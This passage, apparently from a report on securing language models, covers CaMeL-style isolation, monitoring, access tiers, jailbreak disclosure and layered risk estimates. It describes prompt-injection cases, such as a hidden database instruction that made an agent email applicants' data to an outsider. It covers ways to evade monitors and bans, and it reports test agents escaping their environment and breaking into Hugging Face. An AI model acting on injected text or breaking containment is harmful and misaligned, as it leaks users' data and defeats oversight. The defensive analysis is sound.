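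Labels also control who receives private information. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how these labels combine. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document and Ben, Carl and Dora may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a text based on both. A tool that sends information can then refuse any recipient outside that group. The reply to the stranger's question would draw on emails the stranger has no right to read, so the system would stop and ask. The assistant could still do the searching and drafting, which recovers much of what was lost under the strict privilege rule.

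CaMeL's guarantee about actions is control-flow integrity, which means untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs but cannot add a branch that the privileged model did not write. This guarantee does not depend on recognising malicious text, so an attacker cannot get around it by rewording an attack. CaMeL's policies are separate from this guarantee and protect only against what someone thought to forbid. Willison worries about asking ordinary users to write and maintain these policies, and about users getting so many approval requests that they start agreeing to everything.

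### What the protection costs

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with attacks hidden in the data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in its original evaluation while keeping task performance comparable. Later tests confirmed the security result but found a larger drop in task performance.

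In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks. With its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 37.5% of the tasks, about half as many as with the checks off. Many tasks, such as paying a bill from the details in a file, became impossible because they required the agent to act on information from an untrusted source.

Garby and colleagues divided the 144 combinations of task and attack into two groups. In 97 of them, the attacker needed a tool that the user's task would never call, so planning before reading was normally enough to defeat the attack. In the other 47, the legitimate program already contained the steps the attacker needed. Because the first group is larger, a high overall score on such a benchmark can depend heavily on attacks that were easy to stop. In the second group, one model running CaMeL without policy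 checks resisted 138 of 141 attempts, and the other three succeeded.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) compared ten defences on five models, using attacks that an automated system repeatedly revised to make them more effective. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. The filter PIGuard stopped every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini, but the revised attacks succeeded 28% of the time. With PIGuard or another filter, ProtectAI, agents completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks, because the filters removed harmless text that the agents needed.

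Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls to those its task should need, reduced performance less than CaMeL did, by at most seven percentage points. It let through 7.7% of the revised attacks on GPT-4o-mini. A developer who can tolerate an occasional successful attack may reasonably prefer Progent to CaMeL.

Isolation may reduce task success less as models become more capable. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL without policy checks on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that several agents share. CaMeL reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to process data it has never seen, and stronger models are better at this.

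Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, think the usual comparison between defended and undefended agents is unfair to isolation. They report that fixed defences reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30% and use more tokens. But the undefended agents in such comparisons act without asking for approval, whereas many real products ask the user to approve every consequential action, so they counted the approvals.

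With the model o3-mini, an agent that asked for approval before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals across the set of tasks. Adding labels and policies, so that it asked only when an action broke a policy, reduced this to about 32 without reducing the number of tasks completed. FIDES, a system similar to CaMeL, needed about 19. The researchers' own agent, Prudentia, which takes the policies into account when planning, completed 59% of the tasks without any approvals, compared with 24% for the agent that always asked.

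Prudentia can also prompt the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves effort but makes that single decision much more important. The experiment assumed that users would approve the right actions and reject attacks, which is optimistic when users are tired of approval requests.

### Where the boundaries leak

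CaMeL protects one agent, but many systems now divide work among several. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. A hidden instruction in the database caused the system to also email the applicants' details to an outsider. The first two agents had treated the database's contents as untrusted. The third received those contents in a message from another agent. It treated that agent as its user, so it took the contents as trusted instructions.

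They also proved that the problem is general. Suppose a system has at least two such agents, one of its tools returns untrusted data, and the agents can use one result in the next request. Then some user request will let outside data shape an agent's plan, even if every agent is secure on its own.

Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, much as a parameterised query does for a database. In a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and never with multi-CaMeL. The extra protection reduced task success on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average. GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks without CaMeL, but they warn against relying on this, since attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every leading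 model tested.

Software around the interpreter can also leak secrets. Garby and colleagues found ways for secrets to escape CaMeL's tracking. One arose because the labels did not cover the code that restarts a failed program. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also lists such indirect leaks among the system's weaknesses, along with manipulated output and trust in the user's initial request.

To close these leaks, Garby and colleagues designed a programming language in which every value carries a label, and gave a computer-checked proof that the labels work as intended. Their agent completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks on. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attempts. In both, an attacker had replaced a file before the user told the agent to make whatever payment the file specified. Because the agent was doing what the user asked, rules about where data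 may flow could have stopped these attacks only by forbidding such requests, which would also block honest bills.

### When the user is the attacker

All these systems protect the user from someone else. Kolluri and colleagues explicitly assume that the user is trustworthy, so their work does not cover jailbreaks. CaMeL relies on the same assumption, since it lets the privileged model read the user's request directly. The privilege rule does not stop a malicious user either, because a paying customer is entitled to ask questions and read the answers.

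When a user jailbreaks a chatbot to get instructions for a weapon, there is no tool to block, because the harm comes from the answer itself. The only connection left to cut is the one that carries answers to the user, and cutting it would end the service.

Isolation still has some value if the user wants a jailbroken agent to act. An agent without network access can't attack somebody's server. But it may write a program that does, and the user can run that program on another computer. The developer also controls only the tools it hosts, and customers often connect a model to their own tools.

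A product with a narrow purpose can be isolated even from its users. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a furniture shop's chatbot that matches each question to a list of approved requests. It cannot answer a question about nerve agents, but it also leaves unanswered any sensible furniture question that the shop failed to anticipate. This method would not work for a general assistant.

### Narrow tools and components that act on their own

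Nobody can meet the condition of narrow behaviour for the text a language model writes, but isolation can meet it for what an agent does through its tools. For example, a tool for sending email has a recipient, a subject and a body, and a developer can write a rule about each, as an engineer can for the commands to a PLC.

How far this works depends on the tools. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that look at a screen and use a mouse. A click may close a window or delete a file depending on what is under the pointer, so a general rule about clicks would be of little use. The planning model must also plan for many possible screens without seeing any. Its programs contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with five and four on AgentDojo.

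The adapted agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Outside content could not add an action to the program, but a misleading screen could make the agent choose a branch that suited the attacker, such as clicking a malicious advertisement that looked like a cookie consent request. The extra checks tested against this rely on models or on page content that an attacker can influence, so they offer no guarantee.

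Ma and colleagues found that agents were most vulnerable when the user let outside content determine the agent's actions, for instance by asking it to do everything on a list posted online. With no defence, the standard attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of these cases, compared with 64% or less for more specific requests. A company can make its agents safer by giving them specific jobs, but it then has to decide more of the details itself.

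The condition that a component does not act on its own is harder to meet. Unlike a PLC, an agent chooses its next step, and it is useful partly because it finds ways around obstacles. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an inquiry led by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A developer who isolates an agent therefore has to consider attempts to break out as well as in, including through shared services that nobody regarded as a conduit.

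CaMeL and Prudentia both assume that the planning model is trustworthy, so they do not fully limit what a compromised one can do. In Garby and colleagues' language, even a completely compromised planning model's program has only the powers that the tools grant, provided the developer has labelled the data correctly and placed checks on every sensitive tool. The exception is a command that marks untrusted data as trusted, which the agent needs for jobs such as paying a bill whose details are in a file. A developer can restrict that command, but by default the planning model decides when to use it.

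## Monitoring use and restricting who has access

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI found that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, EconoTimes reports in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The company now monitors most internal and external uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools. Monitoring also works when a user jailbreaks a chatbot to get a dangerous answer, a case where isolation does not help. Developers can also restrict who may use the model.

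### Regular traffic and open-ended traffic

Industrial networks are easy to monitor because machines generate most of the traffic. In a waterworks, the control room's computer might request the same pressure readings from each PLC every second. An engineer can record this traffic for a few weeks and use it as a baseline. If an unfamiliar laptop then connects to a PLC, or a known workstation sends a new control program at three in the morning, the monitoring system raises an alarm because the activity departs from the baseline, even if the system does not recognise the attack.

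Comparing activity with a normal baseline suits equipment that cannot check who is sending commands. The group that disrupted American PLCs in 2026 used the manufacturers' own programming software, so its commands would have looked valid. But the connections came from outside the plant, which a monitoring system could have detected. Maintenance work sets off false alarms, however, and a patient attacker may stay close to the baseline. The system also needs data that the attacker cannot alter, unlike the readings on the operators' screens at Natanz.

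A chatbot's traffic has no comparable baseline. The same customer may ask for a wedding speech, a bug fix and the symptoms of mushroom poisoning in one afternoon, which is normal use. The developer therefore has to judge what each conversation means, using classifiers much like the ones that block requests.

### Nine real alarms among ten thousand

Suppose a developer handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 10 are seriously malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Each day it raises 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 1,100 is real. Because there are a million harmless conversations for every malicious one, even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than true ones.

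These numbers are invented, though the false-alarm rate is plausible. Anthropic's second version of its classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless requests, half the rate assumed here. Such errors matter little in a blocking classifier because each one only annoys a user for a moment, but in monitoring, somebody has to review every alarm. If each review took ten minutes, the developer would need about 210 people working eight-hour days to find nine conversations.

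A slower, more expensive model could check the alarms before people read them. If it also keeps 90% of the malicious conversations and wrongly keeps 1% of the harmless ones, about 8 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, which two or three people could read in a day. Together, the two stages miss two out of ten malicious conversations, while the first stage alone misses one.

This calculation assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic. The harmless conversations that the first detector wrongly flags are those that look most dangerous, such as a toxicologist's questions about poisons, and the second model will wrongly flag many of them too.

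The developer can also count alarms by account. Suppose that in one day 2 million ordinary accounts hold five conversations each, and one attacker's account holds all ten malicious ones. If reviewers look only at accounts with three or more alarms in a day, they would see an innocent account because of random errors about once every 50 days, and they would almost certainly see the attacker's. In practice the errors aren't random, because users like the toxicologist may trigger the detector every working day. Reviewers would keep seeing the same innocent accounts until someone checked them and recorded the result.

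Counting alarms by account works badly against an attacker who expects it. If the ten conversations come from ten accounts, no account reaches three alarms. If they come from one account but each looks innocent enough that the detector flags it only 30% of the time, the account reaches three alarms on about 62% of days. Counting is still useful in the second case if the attacker needs several weeks, because the developer has a new chance to catch the account every day.

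### From an alarm to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how automated systems flag a conversation or an account and trained reviewers then read the exchange in context, including the account's behaviour over time. The reviewers can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer investigation or ban the user. A ban may extend to the user's other accounts. If a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

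Anthropic does some of its monitoring offline, on stored conversations, after the model has answered. This allows slower analysis and comparison across many conversations, but it requires Anthropic to keep them. Starting with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic therefore keeps all traffic to these models, and to future ones of similar ability, for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It expects the data to reveal new jailbreaks and attacks spread across many requests.

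AI developers get some of their leads on misuse from outside the company. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists partner organisations and public sources alongside the company's own detection tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation of a scam network in Cambodia that began with a lead from WhatsApp. Outside leads matter because criminals often use several services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation, so one developer may see only a part that looks harmless.

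Anthropic reports that it banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). These totals cover every kind of violation, including use from countries that Anthropic doesn't serve, and a single organisation can open thousands of fake accounts. The totals therefore don't measure how many dangerous users the company caught.

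Users appealed about 398,000 times in the first half of 2026. Anthropic reversed its decision in 42,000 cases, which is about one in ten appeals but only 0.4% of the bans. The true share of mistaken bans could be higher, because some innocent users will not have appealed.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It scores each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the user's apparent intentions and skill, how much the model could help and the likely harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the increase.

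The study also found that two obvious warning signs, a user's technical skill and the number of attack techniques they tried, correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (0.28 and 0.27). The account with the maximum score belonged to a group that had Claude carry out much of an espionage campaign by itself. That account used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many.

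Asking for help to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network was the best single marker. The 54 users who did this averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Anthropic is now building detectors for long sequences of autonomous actions, which may separate attackers from other users better than any single request. But all 832 accounts had already been caught, so the study provides little evidence about users whom monitoring missed.

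### What Anthropic caught, and how late

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It usually does not give the time between first misuse and discovery, but it often indicates roughly how far the work had got.

| Case | Extent of the activity | What a ban could not undo |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion group using a customer's stolen access key | About three weeks on one key | Attacks on other organisations, including a French retail chain |
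| Lone political hacker | A month on stolen keys | Access to the internal systems of at least 14 organisations |
| Bird flu researcher in an unsupported region | Several weeks and thousands of messages | Help with planning and data analysis |
| Virus research proposal written through a reseller | About an hour | A complete grant application |
| Weapons engineers in Yemen | Work on three weapons programmes | A simulation toolkit that runs without Claude |
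| Alibaba copying Claude's reasoning | More than 151 million exchanges from May to July | Training data for Alibaba's own models |

The Yemeni group divided its work among many sessions, so no single session revealed what the group was building. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but let others through. The engineers test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic eventually banned the group and passed information to partners, but by then the group had the toolkit.

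Users can also get around bans. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. They banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. When Claude refused prompts, the platform then began sending them to other companies' more permissive models.

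When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fake accounts, Alibaba's operators switched to a second pool. They were using the accounts for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, and their campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

Monitoring worked better when the harm had not yet begun. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, and Anthropic removed the account before the sites had many readers. A model's developer can see such a campaign while its operators are still writing the posts, whereas a social media company usually discovers it once the posts are circulating.

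Anthropic selected these cases as its most notable, and it could only choose from those it had found. They are good evidence that monitoring catches real campaigns, but we can't use them to estimate what share it catches.

### Campaigns and single answers

Detection helps most when an attacker still has a lot to do. Running fake news sites or developing a missile takes months, so even a late ban may interrupt the work. Hacking can be much quicker. One group in Anthropic's report went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so a review the next morning would have come too late.

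If a single answer can cause the harm, a developer that finds it in the logs a day later cannot recall the text and can only ban the user and call the police. Making a weapon still takes time, materials and skill, so warning the police may prevent an attack, but only if the developer knows who the user is.

Monitoring also makes jailbreaks harder to develop. With Fable 5, Anthropic aims to make any remaining universal jailbreaks take so much time and effort to develop that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. An attacker who needs seven hours of trial and error, as AISI's expert did with one system, will probably trigger the classifiers many times before succeeding, and the developer can ban the account in the meantime.

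Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests, including those its biology classifier stops before the model has answered, so legitimate biologists pay when the classifier blocks them by mistake. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the charges are meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

The time that AISI's testers needed to find a jailbreak gives the developer warning only when an attacker also has to discover one. Someone who gets a working jailbreak from a friend or a criminal forum can use it on the first try. The developer then has to recognise the harmful conversation itself, and faces the same ten thousand false alarms as before.

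### Access to the model

An attacker needs physical access to a phone to use checkm8 on it. The flaw in the boot ROM remained, but this requirement ruled out nearly everyone who might have attacked a given phone. Hosted models have no such natural barrier, because anyone with an internet connection and an email address can usually open an account. A developer can add a barrier by asking users for something harder to get than an email address.

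The simplest way to restrict access is an identity check. *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026), a post on a personal website, describes a check that Anthropic planned to introduce on 8 July. The company can ask for a photo ID and a selfie when it suspects abuse or an underage user. The check makes it harder for users to return after a ban and gives the police a name, but it doesn't establish that a person is harmless.

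According to the same post, the requirement does not apply to corporate customers or to people who use the API, the interface through which other software sends requests to the model. This is a large gap, because several of the operations that Anthropic disrupted used stolen API keys (the secret codes that identify a customer's software) or went through resellers.

In a trusted-user programme, members show who they are and what they need the model for, and the developer relaxes some safeguards for them. OpenAI runs one called Trusted Access for Cyber. IT Brief New Zealand reports that verified members get fewer refusals on approved security tasks, though safeguards still apply to requests that could cause real-world harm.

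A trusted-user programme lets a developer judge requests that a classifier can't, because the developer knows who is asking. Anthropic now thinks such programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. It reached this view after examining two researchers who had used Claude to study venoms and toxins. Its classifier had let most of that work through by design, because the same research could lead to painkillers or to poisons.

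### Mythos 5 for partners, Fable 5 for everyone

Anthropic used both approaches in June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 with the hacking safeguards lifted, to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that defend or run important software. Everyone else got Fable 5. Anthropic also planned a third version for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the hacking safeguards still on. Each group therefore gets only the abilities its work requires, much as an industrial plant gives an engineer access to only one zone.

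At launch, the fallback for blocked requests to Fable 5 was always Opus 4.8. By autumn, Opus 5 was handling blocked requests about biology and chemistry, while Opus 4.8 still handled those about hacking. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger the switch even if the user's words are harmless. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. API customers have to set up the fallback themselves, or they get no answer to blocked requests.

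The fallback makes false alarms less annoying, which lets Anthropic block more. It applied to fewer than 5% of sessions overall at launch, but Fable 5 used it for most questions about biology and chemistry.

The fallback is only as safe as the model that answers. The bird flu researcher did all the work on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on stronger models blocked that kind of research. Anthropic estimates that the researcher gained mostly clerical help. But Opus 5 drafted the virus research proposal in an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The proposal was about weakening a virus, so it was not something the classifiers were meant to block. As the fallback models improve, ordinary users will get more help from them without a jailbreak.

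Among the operations in its September report, Anthropic found only one case of misuse of Fable or Mythos models, which involved distillation. This may be because the access tiers kept attackers on weaker models, or because Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three of the nine months the report covers. Engineers at the Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up after the safeguards spoiled their results.

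Governments have also used tiered access. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the American government's request. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that OpenAI did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. A developer can sort users only by what it knows about them, and in June Anthropic did not know its users' nationalities.

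### Privacy, stolen accounts and excluded defenders

Monitoring means a company stores and sometimes reads what people tell a chatbot. Business customers could previously arrange for Anthropic to keep nothing, but the 30-day rule ended that for its strongest models. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns customers that safety monitoring and potential government visibility are now "adjacent concepts". The post about identity checks says Anthropic may now share personal users' conversations with the police on a "good faith belief", whereas it used to require a subpoena.

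Anthropic replies that it logs every instance of human access, uses the data only for safety, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. It also has a good example of what happens without logs, because the platform behind the chikungunya application had hidden its users' conversations by using a service that retained no data. These points justify keeping records for a short time, but they do not settle when the police should see them.

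Access rules also fail when someone else gets hold of an authorised user's account, key or session. Attackers in Anthropic's report stole customers' API keys from leaky websites and apps, and one group took over sessions in which other people had passed a real identity check. Accounts in trusted-user programmes are an obvious target because they can do more. OpenAI requires individual members with access to its most permissive hacking models to turn on stronger login security, and organisations must attest that their logins resist phishing.

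Developers can also look for changes in how a customer uses the model. A company that only sorts invoices has a fairly regular pattern of use, so requests for help breaking into servers would stand out, as unusual activity does in a plant. The lone hacker partly defeated this kind of monitoring by mixing the attacks with the key owners' own traffic. The strictest access tier has held up better so far. A criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and Anthropic reports that all of them failed.

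Restricting access also keeps out defenders. About 150 organisations received an early version of Mythos in April, and TechSpot reports that they found more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems. Thousands of hospitals, waterworks and small software companies could presumably have found flaws too if they had had access. Anthropic told Axios that it was working on a broader programme but had no clear timeline (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

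For now, Fable 5 will still help with routine work such as fixing known flaws and investigating break-ins. Security professionals can also apply to a verification programme that relaxes the safeguards on Opus. Giving the owners of the most widely used software early access also protects many people who never get access themselves, because they receive the resulting patches. It does not help a waterworks that has an unusual setup or a programmable logic controller (PLC) that cannot be patched.

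### Open-weight models

These measures don't work for an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it. The conversations take place on the user's computer, so the developer has no logs to analyse and no account to ban. In the boot ROM comparison, every user is like someone who already has the phone. The developer could check people's identity before a download, but the first person to pass could give copies to everyone else.

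Developers of hosted models guard their parameters for the same reason. Anthropic had more than 100 security controls to prevent theft when it released Opus 4. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the parameters. The files are so large that copying them at that rate would take a long time, which gives the company a chance to notice the theft. Monitoring works here much as it does in an industrial plant, because the traffic has a measurable normal rate.

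Open-weight models also weaken the controls on hosted ones. Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese military researcher who built targeting software with Claude while running another model on an internal network. After a ban, such a user can continue with the other model. How much capability they lose depends on how far downloadable models lag behind hosted ones, and distillation helps narrow that gap. Anthropic notes that its safeguards do not carry over to models that others train on Claude's answers.

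### Reporting a jailbreak from outside

Developers also rely on outsiders to report jailbreaks that monitoring has missed. Some run bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Before Fable 5 came out, testers in one bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that most people who find a jailbreak have nowhere good to report it. Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, and Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. By their account, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, both companies require researchers to be accepted into a programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's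 agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon, and got only an automatic reply. Someone who gets no useful response after reporting an ordinary software flaw can turn to CERT/CC, which has been passing reports to vendors and coordinating fixes since 1988.

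Barton-Cooper and Gleave also complain that developers grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished rules. A company that advertises how well its model resists attack has a reason to call a jailbreak minor. It may also have a legal reason to ignore the report, because a record that it knew about a danger could help someone suing it for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cannot show that this is why any particular report went unanswered, and they write partly out of frustration with reporting problems themselves. Still, anyone can check the programmes' published terms.

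Google has said a disclosure programme is unsuited to jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. The repair of Fable 5 after Amazon's report supports their view for individual jailbreak techniques, but Google's argument applies better to models' general susceptibility to jailbreaks, which no report will fix.

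The difference affects when a researcher can safely publish. With ordinary software, the researcher stays silent for a few months while the vendor writes a patch, then describes the flaw in full. A variation on a jailbreak may still work after the developer retrains a classifier, so there may never be a safe date for publishing the details. That possibility is the best justification for a long non-disclosure agreement.

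Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that full prompts and harmful outputs should stay secret. They want researchers to be free to describe a jailbreak in general terms after a fix or a set period, and to tell governments and other developers whose models have the same weakness. Under the present agreements, it may be unclear whether a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models is allowed to warn more than one of them.

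Anthropic's newer programme for reporting jailbreaks that enable hacking with Fable 5 already meets most of these demands. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and inform other companies. But the programme pays nothing and does not cover weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the government's intervention in June had more to do with this openness than with any difference in the risks.

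For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse, modelled on CERT/CC, that would take reports year-round, grade them by one standard and notify every affected developer at once. It would also publish how long each developer took to respond. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released a first part of such a system, FLARE-AI, which sends reports about AI models to CERT/CC. Developers do not have to act on the reports they receive.

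## Estimating the residual risk

Filters, isolation, monitoring and access rules each let some attacks through, so whoever runs a language model has to decide whether the residual risk is tolerable. That risk depends on how often harm will happen with every control in place, and on how bad it will be. Chemical engineers have a standard way to calculate the frequency, and the same arithmetic works for a language model, but the numbers it needs are hard to get.

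### Multiplying the layers

The engineers' method is called layer of protection analysis (LOPA). They take one accident, such as a reactor bursting, and one event that could start it, such as a cooling pump failing. They estimate how often the pump fails and list the protections that could stop the accident. Then they multiply the pump's failure rate by each protection's probability of failing when needed.

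Suppose the pump fails once in ten years. The operator misses the alarm one time in ten, and the separate safety system fails to shut down the reactor one time in a hundred. The reactor then bursts 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. If the company tolerates only one such accident in 100,000 years, it has to add another layer of protection. A relief valve that sticks one time in a hundred would bring the rate down to once in a million years.

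A protection counts as a layer only if it could stop the accident by itself, it works independently of the others, and engineers can test it. Two alarms that share a sensor count as one layer, because a broken sensor disables both.

For a language model, the starting event is a serious attempt to get dangerous help. Suppose a developer faces 100 of these a year and has three layers: the model's trained refusals, a classifier that checks requests and a classifier that checks answers. If the layers fail in 10%, 10% and 5% of attempts, the expected number of successes is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years.

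These numbers are invented. Developers publish figures that look like failure probabilities, such as the 4.4% of jailbreak attempts that succeeded against Anthropic's first classifiers, but these figures depend on which attacks the testers chose. The rate at which a relief valve sticks is about the same whoever tests it.

### One weakness in every layer

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose 2% of attempts exploit a weakness that all three layers share. Those attempts produce two successes a year. The other 98 add about 0.05, so the total is roughly 2 a year, or 40 times the first estimate. Making every layer ten times better against ordinary attempts would hardly change the total.

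Industrial plants have this problem too, and engineers call it common-cause failure. If a valve and its backup each stick 1% of the time, independently of each other, both stick once in 10,000 demands. If 5% of each valve's failures have a cause that affects both, such as dirty fluid, both stick at least once in 2,000 demands. Engineers estimate that percentage from maintenance records. They also combine different kinds of equipment, such as a spring-loaded valve and an electronic shutdown, so that one cause is less likely to disable both.

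Maintenance records are useful because dirty fluid turns up at a fairly steady rate. An attacker, however, looks for the shared weakness and, once they find it, can use it every time.

In 2017, attackers used malware known as Triton against the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. It targeted Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers, which were installed to shut the plant down in an emergency. Each controller has three processors that do the same calculation and vote on the result, so one faulty processor cannot cause or prevent a shutdown. This works well against random faults, but all three processors run whatever program an engineer loads, and the attackers were able to load their own code. With the safety system disabled, a further attack on the ordinary controls could have caused an explosion or a release of toxic gas.

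The plant was lucky that a check found a mismatch in the code on the processors, because the controllers then shut the plant down and the shutdown led investigators to the malware. A key switch on the controllers, like the "Run" switch on Rockwell's, could have blocked the attackers' change to the code, but someone had left it in the position that allows programming. American prosecutors later charged an employee of a Russian government research institute. An engineer who treated the plant's controls and its safety system as independent would have multiplied two small probabilities and got too low an estimate of the risk, because one group of attackers could reach both.

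A language model's layers have even more in common, because the model and its classifiers are all learned systems that read the same text. A developer can measure the overlap by running one set of attacks against each layer separately and counting how many beat all of them. The estimate depends on how often the second layer fails when the first has failed, and how often the third fails when both have. If one attack in ten beats the model, half of those also beat the request classifier, and half of those also beat the answer classifier, then 100 attempts a year give 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 successes. A probe that reads the model's activations is probably the closest thing to the spring-loaded valve, because it works from different information.

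Testing each layer separately can also reveal that one has stopped working. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the independent biosecurity group SecureBio, describes tests of an OpenAI model released in November 2026. SecureBio received versions of the model with different safeguards switched on. An early version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening when the biological classifiers were off, although earlier OpenAI models had refused in the same test. Every version refused when all the production safeguards were on. Someone who tested only the finished product would therefore have counted trained refusals as a working layer, even though nearly all the refusals of these requests depended on the classifiers. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test even without the classifiers.

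### Fifty tries

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Gray Swan's public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives such probabilities for 54 models, based on the testing company's own results. Its November 2026 figure for getting help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra is 1.4% per attempt. The table applies the formula to this model and two others from the same month.

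| Model | Break rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 13% | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 21% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 44% | 95% |

At a rate of 1.4% per attempt, the chance of at least one break in 50 independent attempts is about 50%. How long 50 attempts would take depends on what counts as an attempt. Gray Swan defines its figure as the "chance of a break within one attempt". In its public competitions, each message from a user is an attempt, but the chemical benchmark includes attacks that take several messages, so an attempt there may be a whole conversation. Fifty messages might take an evening, while fifty carefully prepared conversations could take a week. Gray Swan also gets its attacks from those competitions, so the 1.4% rate is for jailbreaks that practised people wrote, and a beginner's rate would presumably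 be lower.

Real attempts are not independent either. If the model detects an attack once, it will probably detect it again, so repeating the same attack helps less than the formula implies. An attacker who learns from each failure will succeed more often than the formula implies. An attacker who loses their account after ten suspicious conversations may never have the chance to try fifty.

Gray Swan's latest competition, held in November 2026, shows how widely attackers' success varies. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times, a success rate of 2.8% per message. If every message had that chance of success, a person who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of at least one break. Participants averaged more than 1,200 messages each, yet only 1,179, about a quarter, succeeded. Many people probably sent a few messages and gave up, which would explain part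 of the difference. But those who succeeded averaged 133 breaks each, so skill and the reuse of attacks that worked probably explain a good deal of it too.

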